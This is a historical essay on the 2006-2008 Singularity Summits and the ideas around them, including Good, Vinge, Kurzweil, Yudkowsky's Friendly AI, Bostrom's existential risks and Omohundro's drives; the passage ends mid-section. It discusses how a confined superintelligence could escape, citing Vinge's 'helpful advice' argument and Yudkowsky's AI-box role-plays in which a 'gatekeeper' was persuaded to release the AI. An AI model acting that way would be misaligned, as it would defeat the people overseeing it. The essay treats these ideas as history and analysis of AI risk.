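# The First Three Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2008

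## The ideas and the institute behind the Summits

The Singularity Summits were public conferences on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American nonprofit, co-sponsored the first at Stanford University in May 2006. It organised the next two, in San Francisco in September 2007 and in San Jose in October 2008. "The Singularity" is a predicted point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the future becomes radically different or impossible to foresee. Speakers used the term loosely for several versions of this idea, mainly those of the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. SIAI worried more specifically that an AI able to redesign itself might become very powerful very quickly. Nobody knew how to make sure that such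 an AI would treat people well.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good based the paper on talks given in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Much of the paper is about the brain, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to run on "vast artificial neural circuitry". The passage that later readers remembered is a few lines long, and Vinge (1993) quoted it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

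Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

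The weak point is the word "unquestionably", because a machine's ability to design a better one does not settle how much better the new one will be, or how soon it will arrive. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fit into two years, and if each brings a similar gain, the result is an explosion. If instead the first redesign raises ability by 20 per cent, the second by 10, the third by 5, and so on, ability levels off at less than one and a half times its starting level. Good gave no reason for expecting one pattern over the other. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

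Vinge took up the argument at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* credits Vinge with coining the term "Singularity" in 1983, but Vinge traced the word to an earlier conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. In the 1993 paper, Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for decades, Vinge also gave a range that could be checked, saying it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The first Summit met in 2006, near the start of that range.

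The forecast rested on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Once a greater intelligence was driving progress, it could create still greater ones at shorter intervals, and human models of the future would stop working. Vinge compared this to the position of animals, which cannot follow what people do with the power to think ahead. The forecast might also fail, Vinge wrote, if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might stall before any machine "woke up".

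Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed using such machines safely by physically confining them or building rules into them. Vinge replied that a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly could surely, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous model. He thought competition would also defeat a ban, because a country that banned the work would leave it to somebody else. Vinge believed people had some freedom to choose the starting conditions,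 but admitted that it might be hard to identify the right choices.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made a different case and reached a much larger public. Kurzweil argued that, across computing as a whole, the power a given sum buys keeps doubling at short intervals because engineers use each generation of technology to make the next. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and thirty multiply it by about a billion, so modest yearly growth produces enormous numbers within a lifetime. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release for the Stanford Summit to an email list. It included Kurzweil's predictions that computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so well that a judge takes it for a person, by 2029, and that civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent" by the 2040s.

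Good's argument gives no timetable and requires only one sufficiently capable machine. Kurzweil's doesn't depend on such a machine, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that more computation will produce more intelligence. Vinge also relied on hardware progress, but had allowed that developing the software would probably be "a tricky process" with many false starts. People at the Summits often spoke of "the Singularity" as if these arguments were a single thesis. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky of SIAI tried to clear up this confusion by dividing Singularity thinking into three schools.

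### SL4 and *Creating Friendly AI*

People discussed the Singularity on email lists before there were conferences about it. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this talk ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly, and in 1998 he tried to organize a more focused discussion. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts that 34 people were invited to comment on Vinge's idea and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list, which was for enthusiasts of radical technology. The invitees included Good, Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who was eighteen or nineteen at the time.

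Yudkowsky soon started SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list for people who wanted to go further. He held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and the list was for the most shocking level. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. Moderators kept discussion on topic, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one.

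An early participant describes the list in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. The main subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as broad a range of problems as people can, and members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, which persuaded the participant but not everyone. The participant remembers Drexler, Hanson, Christine Peterson, Max More and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel among the big names of those years, but is unsure which of them were on SL4. Drexler, Peterson and More were all listed as speakers for the 2006 Summit at Stanford.

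Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer to the question of danger in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft for comment on 18 April, and version 1.0 followed on 15 June. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however much more advanced they might become.

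The qualification matters because of what Yudkowsky called recursive self-enhancement, now usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI improves its own design, then uses the improved design to improve itself again. Good had begun with a machine far more intelligent than any human, but Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that the process could start in a system without general intelligence. A "seed AI", designed for self-improvement, might then reach superintelligence, an intellect greatly exceeding the best human minds in practically every field. In a slow or "soft" takeoff, the AI would take months or years to rise past human level. In a hard takeoff, it would reach superintelligence within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky considered a hard takeoff the most likely case and the one to plan for.

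To explain why one should plan for it, Yudkowsky compared two people working on a toll bridge. The cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while the cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. He argued that a designer of Friendly AI should think like the engineer, and assume that the AI can rewrite its own goals, that nobody can shut it down in time, and that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical mistakes. Safeguards that depend on the AI being stupid or believing something false might work for a while and would then "fail utterly". Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge about confinement, and later tested the point in role-plays, playing a confined AI that tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to release it. Timelines lists three such games between 2002 and 2005, all ending in release. They show that some people can be persuaded,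 but Vinge had claimed much more than that.

Yudkowsky thought walls and fixed rules were inadequate, and he divided the designer's task into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn what is right) and structure (building one that wants to learn it). In his view, only structure was unique to Friendly AI, while the other two resembled problems that any AI project would have to solve. A list of prohibitions would contain errors, but an AI with a sound structure would see them as errors to correct, and would continue to do so as it grew more capable.

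Yudkowsky considered a sceptic's example of an AI that is told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, and kills everyone by turning the solar system into computing equipment. Yudkowsky replied that the story works because every listener can see that this would be unfriendly. An AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction might not make the mistake. But Yudkowsky's own division between acquisition and structure implies that an AI could understand a judgement without being motivated by it, and the proposal depends entirely on getting the structure right before the AI becomes too strong to correct.

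### From accelerating the Singularity to making it safe

SIAI was then less than a year old. The institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, gives its founding year as 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, the institute's first tax return dates its incorporation to July. The fuller chronology of the institute gives the date as 27 July. The founders were Yudkowsky, then twenty, and Brian and Sabine Atkins.

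MIRI later wrote that their purpose was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 1999 Yudkowsky had launched a list for "Singularitarians", and its announcement, *LIST*, similarly described them as interested in bringing the Singularity about "as fast as possible". According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute changed direction in the same years.

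The change was more gradual than this suggests. From the start, the mission on SIAI's tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so for a time the institute wanted AI to be both friendly and built quickly. The emphasis on speed later faded, and it lasted longest on the institute's website.

In April 2006 a critic named Kip Werking commented on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on Fight Aging!, a site about extending healthy life. He wrote that SIAI's members seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, whom SIAI had named advocacy director in 2004, replied that everyone was "horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster". Werking asked why, then, they spent so much effort on hastening it. He saw the obvious answer, that a careful group could keep a careless one from getting there first, but thought it at best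 unclear whether speeding up or slowing down improved the odds of a good outcome.

Tyler Emerson, SIAI's executive director since 2004, called the charge absurd. The intent was to find out whether Friendly AI was viable as a way of ensuring an acceptable intelligence explosion and, if research showed that it was, to build it. Werking went to SIAI's website and came back with quotations. One said that the institute existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", so that people would enjoy its benefits sooner. It contained no "if". (The same sentence also spoke of making sure that the projects which brought the Singularity about did so with full awareness of the implications, which Werking quoted but did not dwell on.)

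Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date and that it had given Werking a wrong impression. SIAI was not confident that an intelligence explosion would turn out well, and Emerson disliked having to say so. Emerson argued that the problem was worth working on because someone would probably achieve recursive self-improvement some day, and people would then "either face or succumb to the perceived dangers". Money was lacking, and too few exceptional people were studying the problem.

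Werking accepted the premise but denied that it gave anyone a reason to act, comparing activism to casting one vote in a presidential election. Werking also asked why, if the event was so dreadful, people should not try to delay it, "even for a day". Emerson thanked Werking for the discussion but did not answer the question.

The exchange is good evidence of what SIAI's director wanted the public to understand a month before the Summit. The press release of 13 April, which gave SIAI's main goal as ensuring "the creation of beneficial AI", supports this. But Emerson's "if" applied only to whether SIAI would build a Friendly AI, not to what it would do if Friendly AI proved unworkable while others pressed ahead. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, a position much closer to Werking's suggestion than to Emerson's plan.

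### Peter Thiel

SIAI had begun to raise the money that Emerson wanted. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital, offered to match donations to SIAI up to $100,000 in a fundraiser that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Donors gave enough for SIAI to receive the full match. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February. These dates come from Timelines, which draws on SIAI's news page.

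Thiel's reasons for taking an interest are harder to establish. Fight Aging! at first credited Emerson with turning a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group and eventually winning Thiel as adviser and patron. Emerson emailed a correction, saying that Thiel had become involved partly out of admiration for SIAI's "vision and objectives", and above all for Yudkowsky's work. This account is plausible, and Emerson gave up some personal credit by offering it, but it is secondhand and comes from someone whose job was to raise money on the strength of that vision.

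Emerson asked for another correction in the same email. The post had called SIAI the "principal driving force" behind the coming Summit, which Emerson thought only partly accurate. Emerson described the Summit as a Stanford event, organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program and co-sponsored by SIAI. Emerson was nonetheless the first media contact on the press release and was to moderate the day with Thiel.

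## Stanford, May 2006: a free event at a university

The first Summit took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford Memorial Auditorium. It ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., according to Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006), and entry was free for anyone who reserved a seat. Eleven people gave talks, and Peter Thiel and Tyler Emerson moderated.

### Host, sponsors and founders

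The host was Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches undergraduates and master's students about the relationship between people and computers. The press release that Yudkowsky forwarded lists six co-sponsors: SIAI; Clarium Capital Management, Thiel's hedge fund; KurzweilAI.net, a website Kurzweil founded, with more than 600 articles on AI and related technologies; the Stanford Transhumanist Association, which two freshmen started in 2004 to spread awareness of how new technology would affect humanity; MINE, a San Francisco design studio; and United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company working on heart disease, cancer and infections. The release does not include the amount each co-sponsor paid.

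Emerson had told Fight Aging! that this was a Stanford event and not an SIAI one. Stanford was the host and provided the hall and web address, but Emerson seems to have done much of the organising. In *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*, Christine Peterson, one of the speakers, thanked Emerson in advance for "putting it together". Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes Kurzweil's publicist, who wrote on the day that Emerson had "led this effort in conjunction with Kurzweil". Emerson may have thought that a university's name would help an unfamiliar subject more than SIAI's would. Stanford's representative, Todd Davies, took no side, and said only that some people wanted to hasten the Singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

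After the Summit became a series, accounts of its founding left out Stanford. The press release for the 2008 Summit named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel, and other accounts name Yudkowsky instead of the institute. These accounts differ only in who represents SIAI. The 2008 version has the best support as a description of who did the work in 2006, because people involved in the event credited Emerson at the time.

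### Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun

Thiel opened the day by talking about chess, according to Short Distance Ahead's *The Year Was 2006*, a much later essay drafted with AI. Thiel said that people had once treated skill at chess as a mark of high intelligence, but decided that chess could not be very important after computers became better at it. Thiel called this an "anti-AI bias", but was unsure whether computers would overtake people at everything else.

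Kurzweil's keynote was "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?" The organisers had announced that it would also address how humans could stay in control, but the people who took notes mostly wrote down the forecasts. According to Dick Lepre, who wrote about economics and described the day on Daily Kos, Kurzweil argued that brain scanning would reveal how the brain works within about twenty years, and that computer chips and AI software would keep improving. Together, these trends would produce a machine that could think as well as a person and more than a billion times faster.

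Other speakers who accepted the general idea thought these dates were too early. Kurzweil answered by citing the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years. According to Lepre's account of the talk, the project was 1 per cent complete at the halfway point and finished the rest in the next five years. Getting from 1 per cent to 100 takes only seven doublings. But researchers knew roughly how long the genome was, so they could tell what 1 per cent of it meant. Nobody had a comparable measure of progress in understanding the brain, so nobody could say how many doublings remained.

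Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would have the power of a human brain by 2020, and that by the late 2020s artificial blood cells would let a person sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour. He also said that within fifteen years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year, but this had not happened by 2021.

Kurzweil had already addressed the question of control in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he wrote that AI would share human values because it would be so closely built into human bodies and brains. This depends on a soft takeoff, because people would have to merge with the machines about as fast as the machines improved, and a hard takeoff would leave no time for that.

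Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke second. In April 2000 he had organised a conference at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, and Kurzweil took part, according to The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* Hofstadter's 2006 talk was titled "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". He used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, according to steve.blog's *Short Attention Span Theater*.

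Hofstadter also asked for much more rigorous discussion of the subject. One member of the audience, writing in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, considered this his best point. A Short Distance Ahead quotes Hofstadter as saying he would be "very surprised" if anything like the Singularity happened in the next 100 to 200 years. If it did, the question would be whether people became "animals in the zoo", died out, or carried on alongside the machines like ants. The essay gives no source for these words, but they fit his statements elsewhere that such machines were a long way off and would be terrible for people if they came.

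Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the Singularity and instead described what machines could already do. His team had built Stanley, a car with no driver or remote control. In 2005 it won the $2 million Grand Challenge, a race run by the American military research agency DARPA. The course followed dirt roads through the Mojave Desert for more than 132 miles, and the teams received the map two hours before the start. Thrun joked that loading it took thirty seconds and that his team spent the rest of the time drinking beer. In the previous year's race, no vehicle had completed even a tenth of the course.

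Thrun said Stanford had only narrowly beaten the next three finishers, and called the result a victory for the field. The next race, planned for November 2007, would require cars to obey California's traffic laws on city streets. Stanley was good evidence that one part of AI had improved very quickly in a year, but because the car could only drive, it was not evidence about general intelligence.

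### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the dangers

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, spoke about existential risks. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) has the full text. Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probably. An existential risk, the extreme case, would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, past wars, epidemics and earthquakes were "mere ripples", because humanity recovered from all of them.

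Bostrom argued that the main danger comes from human activity. People have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for at least 100,000 years, so these are unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in each century, the odds of surviving a thousand centuries would be less than one in 20,000. This record of survival is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since only a species that survived can have such a record. It is also no evidence that technologies nobody has used before are safe.

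Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and his examples included a badly programmed superintelligence. "Crunches" leave people alive but permanently unable to develop further. In a "shriek", civilisation advances, but only into a narrow and undesirable form, perhaps because of a flawed superintelligence or because a single uploaded human mind takes over. "Whimpers" are slow losses of everything people value. He thought a badly programmed superintelligence was easiest to imagine after a rapid takeoff, but that it was also a threat after a slow one.

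Bostrom cited two estimates of the risk. The astronomer Martin Rees had put it at 50 per cent over the next century, and the philosopher John Leslie at 30 per cent over the next five centuries. Bostrom's own figure was 25 per cent. He admitted that all these numbers were more or less "grabbed from a hat", and that people who believe the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. His argument did not depend on their accuracy, since even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of losing the whole human future would justify far more effort than anyone was making.

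To explain the neglect, he described an experiment in which people said what they would pay to keep birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If a hundredfold difference in the number of deaths barely changes the response, people may well fail to respond to the difference between a large disaster and an existential one. Bostrom told the philanthropists present that, at least on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by even a tiny amount was arguably worth more than anything else they could do. He was less sure how to do it, because measures that look helpful can increase the danger.

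Yudkowsky's talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", focused on one such risk. He argued that people underrate intelligence because they deal only with other people, who are all far more intelligent than mice or lizards. According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he went on to argue that human intelligence has already transformed the world, and that an AI with access to its own source code could start the intelligence explosion that Good had proposed. The result could "reshape the universe more than all human actions up to this point", so he thought the present generation had a responsibility to shape it.

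Hofstadter objected to a diagram in Yudkowsky's talk. It showed a line running from low intelligence to high, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together at the left and the line continuing to the right. Yudkowsky recalls in Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model* that Hofstadter said Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who had admired Hofstadter since childhood, was speechless.

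They may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's argument was about the design of brains, and all humans have the same parts in much the same arrangement. Judged by achievement, Einstein is far from nearly everyone, even though the difference in design is small. The disagreement matters because a narrow human range suggests that an AI might pass through it quickly, leaving little warning between a machine that seems stupid and one that outthinks everybody. But the diagram cannot establish this by itself because it doesn't show how fast AI would progress, and even a short distance takes a long time to cross if progress is slow.

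### McKibben and the remaining speakers

Bill McKibben, the author and environmentalist, spoke from Maine through a video system that projected him life-size. His talk, "Being good enough", was directed against people who hoped to live forever, whom he called "immortalists". He said that people should aim to live, not to live forever. He argued that people were less happy than they had been fifty years earlier, although they had more of almost everything, and so should be suspicious of the promise that further technology would make life better.

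One live blogger, quoted by Fight Aging!, called this a straw man, because the futurists he knew cared as much about living now as about living longer. He added that McKibben had confused correlation with cause. The second complaint is fair, since many things besides technology changed in those fifty years. But if great gains in wealth had failed to make people happier, that was a problem for anyone promising happiness from further gains, whether or not technology had made them unhappy.

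MIRI lists audio recordings of all the talks but a transcript only of Yudkowsky's, and the written accounts give little more than the titles of several talks. The novelist Cory Doctorow spoke on "Singularity or Dark Age?", John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation on theories of accelerating change, and the futurist Max More on whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom". Eric Drexler discussed nanotechnology that could build more complex nanotechnology, a feedback loop like Good's but in manufacturing. Peterson wrote in her abstract that it was already possible to identify some conditions for a future that would suit both people and the biosphere, but she did not name them there.

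### Hibbard's complaint about regulation

Three days before the event, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected that nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, argued that the audience should hear the case for regulation, but did not try to prove that it was needed. He had in mind treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear weapons, and a public movement like the one for consumer safety. He thought James Hughes was the obvious speaker and wondered why the organisers had not included him.

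By Hibbard's account, Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but seemed pessimistic about regulating AI, on the grounds that a greater intelligence would always get round measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard proposed designing AI that did not want to harm people, and he believed SIAI agreed. He was unimpressed by Kurzweil's hope that AI would share human values, because some humans' values had caused others great misery. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky saw the dangers clearly but had contempt for regulation. In Hibbard's view, SIAI meant to build a friendly AI that would take over before governments could react, and this plan was very unlikely to work. McKibben wanted a total ban on the new technologies, which Hibbard thought shameful and politically impossible.

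That left Bostrom, who Hibbard hoped might speak up for regulation, but he did not. Bostrom's closing list of things to consider included institutions, communities of scholars and policymakers, disease surveillance and a search for dangerous asteroids. For AI, it included research into Friendly AI but did not mention laws. The published titles and advance questions for the other talks do not mention regulation either. Hibbard was largely right, although McKibben, who was on the programme, wanted governments to go much further than Hibbard did.

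He recorded one reply, from Jeff Medina, who suggested that he submit questions to the Summit. Hibbard sent two messages. Hughes spoke at the 2007 Summit, but it is unclear whether the complaint had anything to do with that.

### The audience and the press

About 1,800 people came. The event listing by michaelroyames (2006) gave around 1,800 seats, and according to a comment beneath it, the organisers had offered places to the first 200 people on the waiting list to respond. Kurzweil's publicist reported "1,800+ seats filled" and another 1,000 people waiting. A Short Distance Ahead puts "more than two thousand" in the hall, again without a source. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from someone who was there and had every reason to make the crowd sound large.

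The *San Francisco Chronicle* ran a preview the day before. Its opening, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, described the Singularity as the point at which an intelligence gains the ability to improve its own programming rapidly and becomes too powerful to predict. This was much closer to SIAI's idea than to Kurzweil's curves, even though Kurzweil was the famous speaker. The first person it quoted was Yudkowsky, who said that the outcome could be very good or "very, very bad if we get it wrong".

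The audience received the doubters well. One blogger reported that the largest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views", which surprised him at a technology event in Silicon Valley. Lepre was "stunned" by the fears he heard from both speakers and audience, and attributed them to a dislike of technology. Both men were enthusiasts, and "reactionary" was their word for people who disagreed with them. They are credible witnesses because they would have preferred to report the opposite. Many of those present were evidently ready to hear that advanced AI might go badly. But they were applauding restraint, which doesn't show that they supported SIAI's remedy of building a Friendly AI.

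The attendee who wrote for Science and Reason had gone to Stanford planning to write about the day, but two months later he had little to report. He could not see "much 'science' in these ideas". He did find Kurzweil interesting beyond the extrapolated curves, and perhaps the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun. He complained that most of the day went to the easy task of debating whether the Singularity would be good or bad, rather than the hard one of working out what technology will be able to do.

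LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, complained that the speakers worked in isolation and had no common vocabulary. A week after the Summit, many leading AGI researchers met for a workshop in Maryland, and LaBlogga thought both groups preferred theory to action. She suggested regular technical meetings and a shared roadmap. Her point about vocabulary was a good one, since Kurzweil and Yudkowsky used the same name for two different theories.

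### The Turing test and Hofstadter's doubts since 2006

Kurzweil continued to defend his forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In July 2006 he told a meeting of leading AI researchers that they could be confident of this happening within 25 years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie shoelaces, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

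Kurzweil's forecast came true four years early, at least for the test in its ordinary form. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time, for five minutes, then decide which was which. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona it did much worse. The conversations were also far shorter than the two-hour interviews Kurzweil had agreed to in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on the forecast.

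GPT-4.5 did so in a different way from the one Lepre heard about at Stanford. It learned from enormous quantities of text, and its makers did not need to scan and understand a human brain. Kurzweil was right about the date and the importance of computing power, but wrong about how much neuroscience would have to come first.

Hofstadter's position changed more. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said he preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid", and that human life would end if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass. He could say this fairly calmly while he believed it was far away. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said his core beliefs were collapsing and humanity might soon be eclipsed and left behind. Asked what he meant by "soon", he said part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

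## San Francisco, September 2007: two days on artificial intelligence

SIAI ran the second Summit itself, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. The theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Admission to the Stanford Summit had been free, but SIAI charged $50 for a reserved seat on both days, two lunches and a reception on Saturday night. Emerson wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that the low price was meant to attract a large audience. The attached press release quotes Emerson as saying that only a small group of scientists knew about the central issues, "which is why I have created the summit".

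Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, a preview for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, described Thiel as a principal backer. Thiel would not say how much he had given. Emerson told Abate that Thiel came to SIAI after Christine Peterson, who held regular salons for Silicon Valley thinkers, invited him to dinner with Yudkowsky and the two men got on.

### A programme of researchers and founders

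Ten of the 17 speakers named in the press release did research on AI or ran companies that built it. Peter Norvig was director of research at Google and had written the field's leading textbook. Rodney Brooks was a roboticist at MIT and a founder of iRobot, which had sold more than 2.5 million household robots. Of the eleven people who gave talks at Stanford, only Kurzweil, Peterson and Yudkowsky returned, and Kurzweil appeared by video link.

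Some of the founders presented AGI as a business. Barney Pell's company, Powerset, was building a search engine that could read ordinary sentences. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (Orban, 2007) reports that Pell said most AI researchers avoided AGI because it was very hard and few people would fund it. He expected this to change once better AI led to better products, since the revenue would pay for more research. He would consider it real progress when a machine could do the jobs employers give to high school students.

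Sam Adams of IBM spoke on "Superstition and Forgetfulness". His project, Joshua Blue, aimed to give a computer the abilities of a three-year-old. *More on the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) explains the talk's title with the example of a person who presses a button and sees a light come on. The first time, the person cannot know whether the button caused the light, but the brain records the coincidence anyway. Adams called such unproven patterns superstitions, and thought a learning machine would need both to form them and to forget most of them. IBM had put the project on hold until hardware and virtual worlds improved.

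Thiel spoke about investment. According to a transcript, he called AI "so out of fashion" that it was perhaps the only theme that made sense for a venture capitalist. He thought the Singularity would bring either the biggest boom ever or the end of the world. Since investors could profit only from the boom, anyone who took the idea seriously had to bet on it. If Thiel was right, high share prices don't show that investors think AI is safe, because they would buy the same shares even if they thought it was dangerous.

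### Yudkowsky's three schools

In his first talk, Yudkowsky tried to clarify what people meant by "the Singularity". In a short text published the same month, he described three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The school of accelerating change, which includes Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

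Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, just as nobody could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing chess as well as it did.

The third school, the intelligence explosion, was that of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that smarter minds would be better at making still smarter minds. Its strong claim is that, on average, each improvement would trigger more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reached superintelligence.

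None of these implies the others. Technology could accelerate for a century without producing a mind smarter than a person. A superhuman mind could be unpredictable and still be unable to improve itself, and a self-improving one could come from a single insight after decades of stagnation. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims clash. Extending Kurzweil's curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099 means making a prediction that the event horizon claim rules out. The forecast also conflicts with an intelligence explosion, after which progress would no longer follow the curves. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three together into "Singularity paste", and begged the audience, "for the love of cute kittens", to define the word before using it.

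Good's argument leaves out a condition, that each improvement must lead on average to more than one other. If each leads to 0.9 others, the chain dies out after about ten in all. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. Yudkowsky's text offers no evidence that the number is above one. During the Summit, an anonymous reader raised much the same doubt on the technology site Slashdot, in runamock's (2007) thread *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*. Another reader replied that this was "the Nerd Rapture" and that heresy would not be tolerated.

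To show how fast such a process might run, Yudkowsky compared the speeds of brains and computers. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

But a fast mind still has to wait for physical processes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a later analysis, separates improvements in software, which are delayed by the time it takes to train a new model, from improvements in chip production, which require new factories. The example is most persuasive for software. Yudkowsky, however, thought software was the obstacle. He said that a billion operations a second might be enough for an intelligence explosion, but that people would need another hundred years of science to know what program to run.

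### Omohundro's four drives

Steve Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems and sat on SIAI's advisory board, asked how a self-improving AI would behave. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that its behaviour would become more predictable as it changed its design. Whatever their original design, such systems would come to resemble the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks.

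Omohundro began his argument by noting that any activity uses space, time, matter and usable energy. He called a trait that wastes these resources a "vulnerability". Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley has one, and will drive in circles forever. Evolution removes such traits only if they harm an animal in situations it actually encounters. Omohundro had, for example, watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A system that can inspect its own design could look for vulnerabilities in advance, and would have a reason to remove them.

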